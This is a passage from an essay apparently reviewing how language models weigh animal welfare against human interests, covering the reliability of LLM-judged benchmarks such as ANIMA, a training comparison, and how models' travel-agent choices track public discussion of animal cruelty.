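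Language models scored the conversations, and human experts only partly agreed with their scores. In a sample of 40 conversations, the correlation between the automated scores and three experts' scores was 0.47 for the turns with pushback. The automated scores were also 0.27 higher on average. The experts agreed even less with one another, so the small gap between Mistral Small and Grok 4.3 is weak evidence of a real difference. Claude Opus 4.7 also had a different automated judge from the other six models, so its lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

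ANIMA, a set of questions about animal welfare, has a similar weakness. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, use a language model to mark the answers and haven't yet checked its marks against experts' judgments. But ANIMA separates some abilities that the other tests combine. One criterion is whether an answer prioritizes preventing harm to many animals over preventing harm to a few, and another is whether it suggests alternatives that spare animals at little extra cost, which is roughly what a tolerance band requires.

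A model can be better than another at one of these abilities and worse at others. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of a small model on documents about animal welfare and another on questions and answers. The first was better at taking numbers of animals into account but slightly worse at suggesting cheap alternatives and explaining trade-offs. An overall score would hide that difference. The criterion about numbers compares animals only with other animals, so a model could meet it fully and still put any human interest, however trivial, ahead of animals.

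### Whether common opinion is evidence

Even a perfect measurement of how people weigh animals against humans wouldn't show that those weights are right. Critics of Kagan argue that people's intuitions about animals are biased in their own favour, and a survey can't distinguish a biased intuition from a sound one. In the boat test, for example, children favoured humans much less than adults did, and Kahane and Caviola suggest that the full adult view probably emerges only in early adulthood. The test results don't show whether adults have learned something true about the value of human life or absorbed a prejudice.

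Agreement between language models and people can't settle the question, because the models learned from what people have written. The models' choices as travel agents show how closely their choices and that writing may be connected. On average, the ten models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2% of the time.

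Brazilek and colleagues compared these rates with the share of public discussion of each activity that concerned animal welfare, using web searches, news articles and Wikipedia. Models tended to avoid activities for which this share was larger (the rank correlation was 0.58). With only 13 scenarios, this is no more than suggestive, and the correlation may reflect that people criticise the cruellest activities most. But if the models are following publicity, they will give little protection to animals such as camels until people write more about them.
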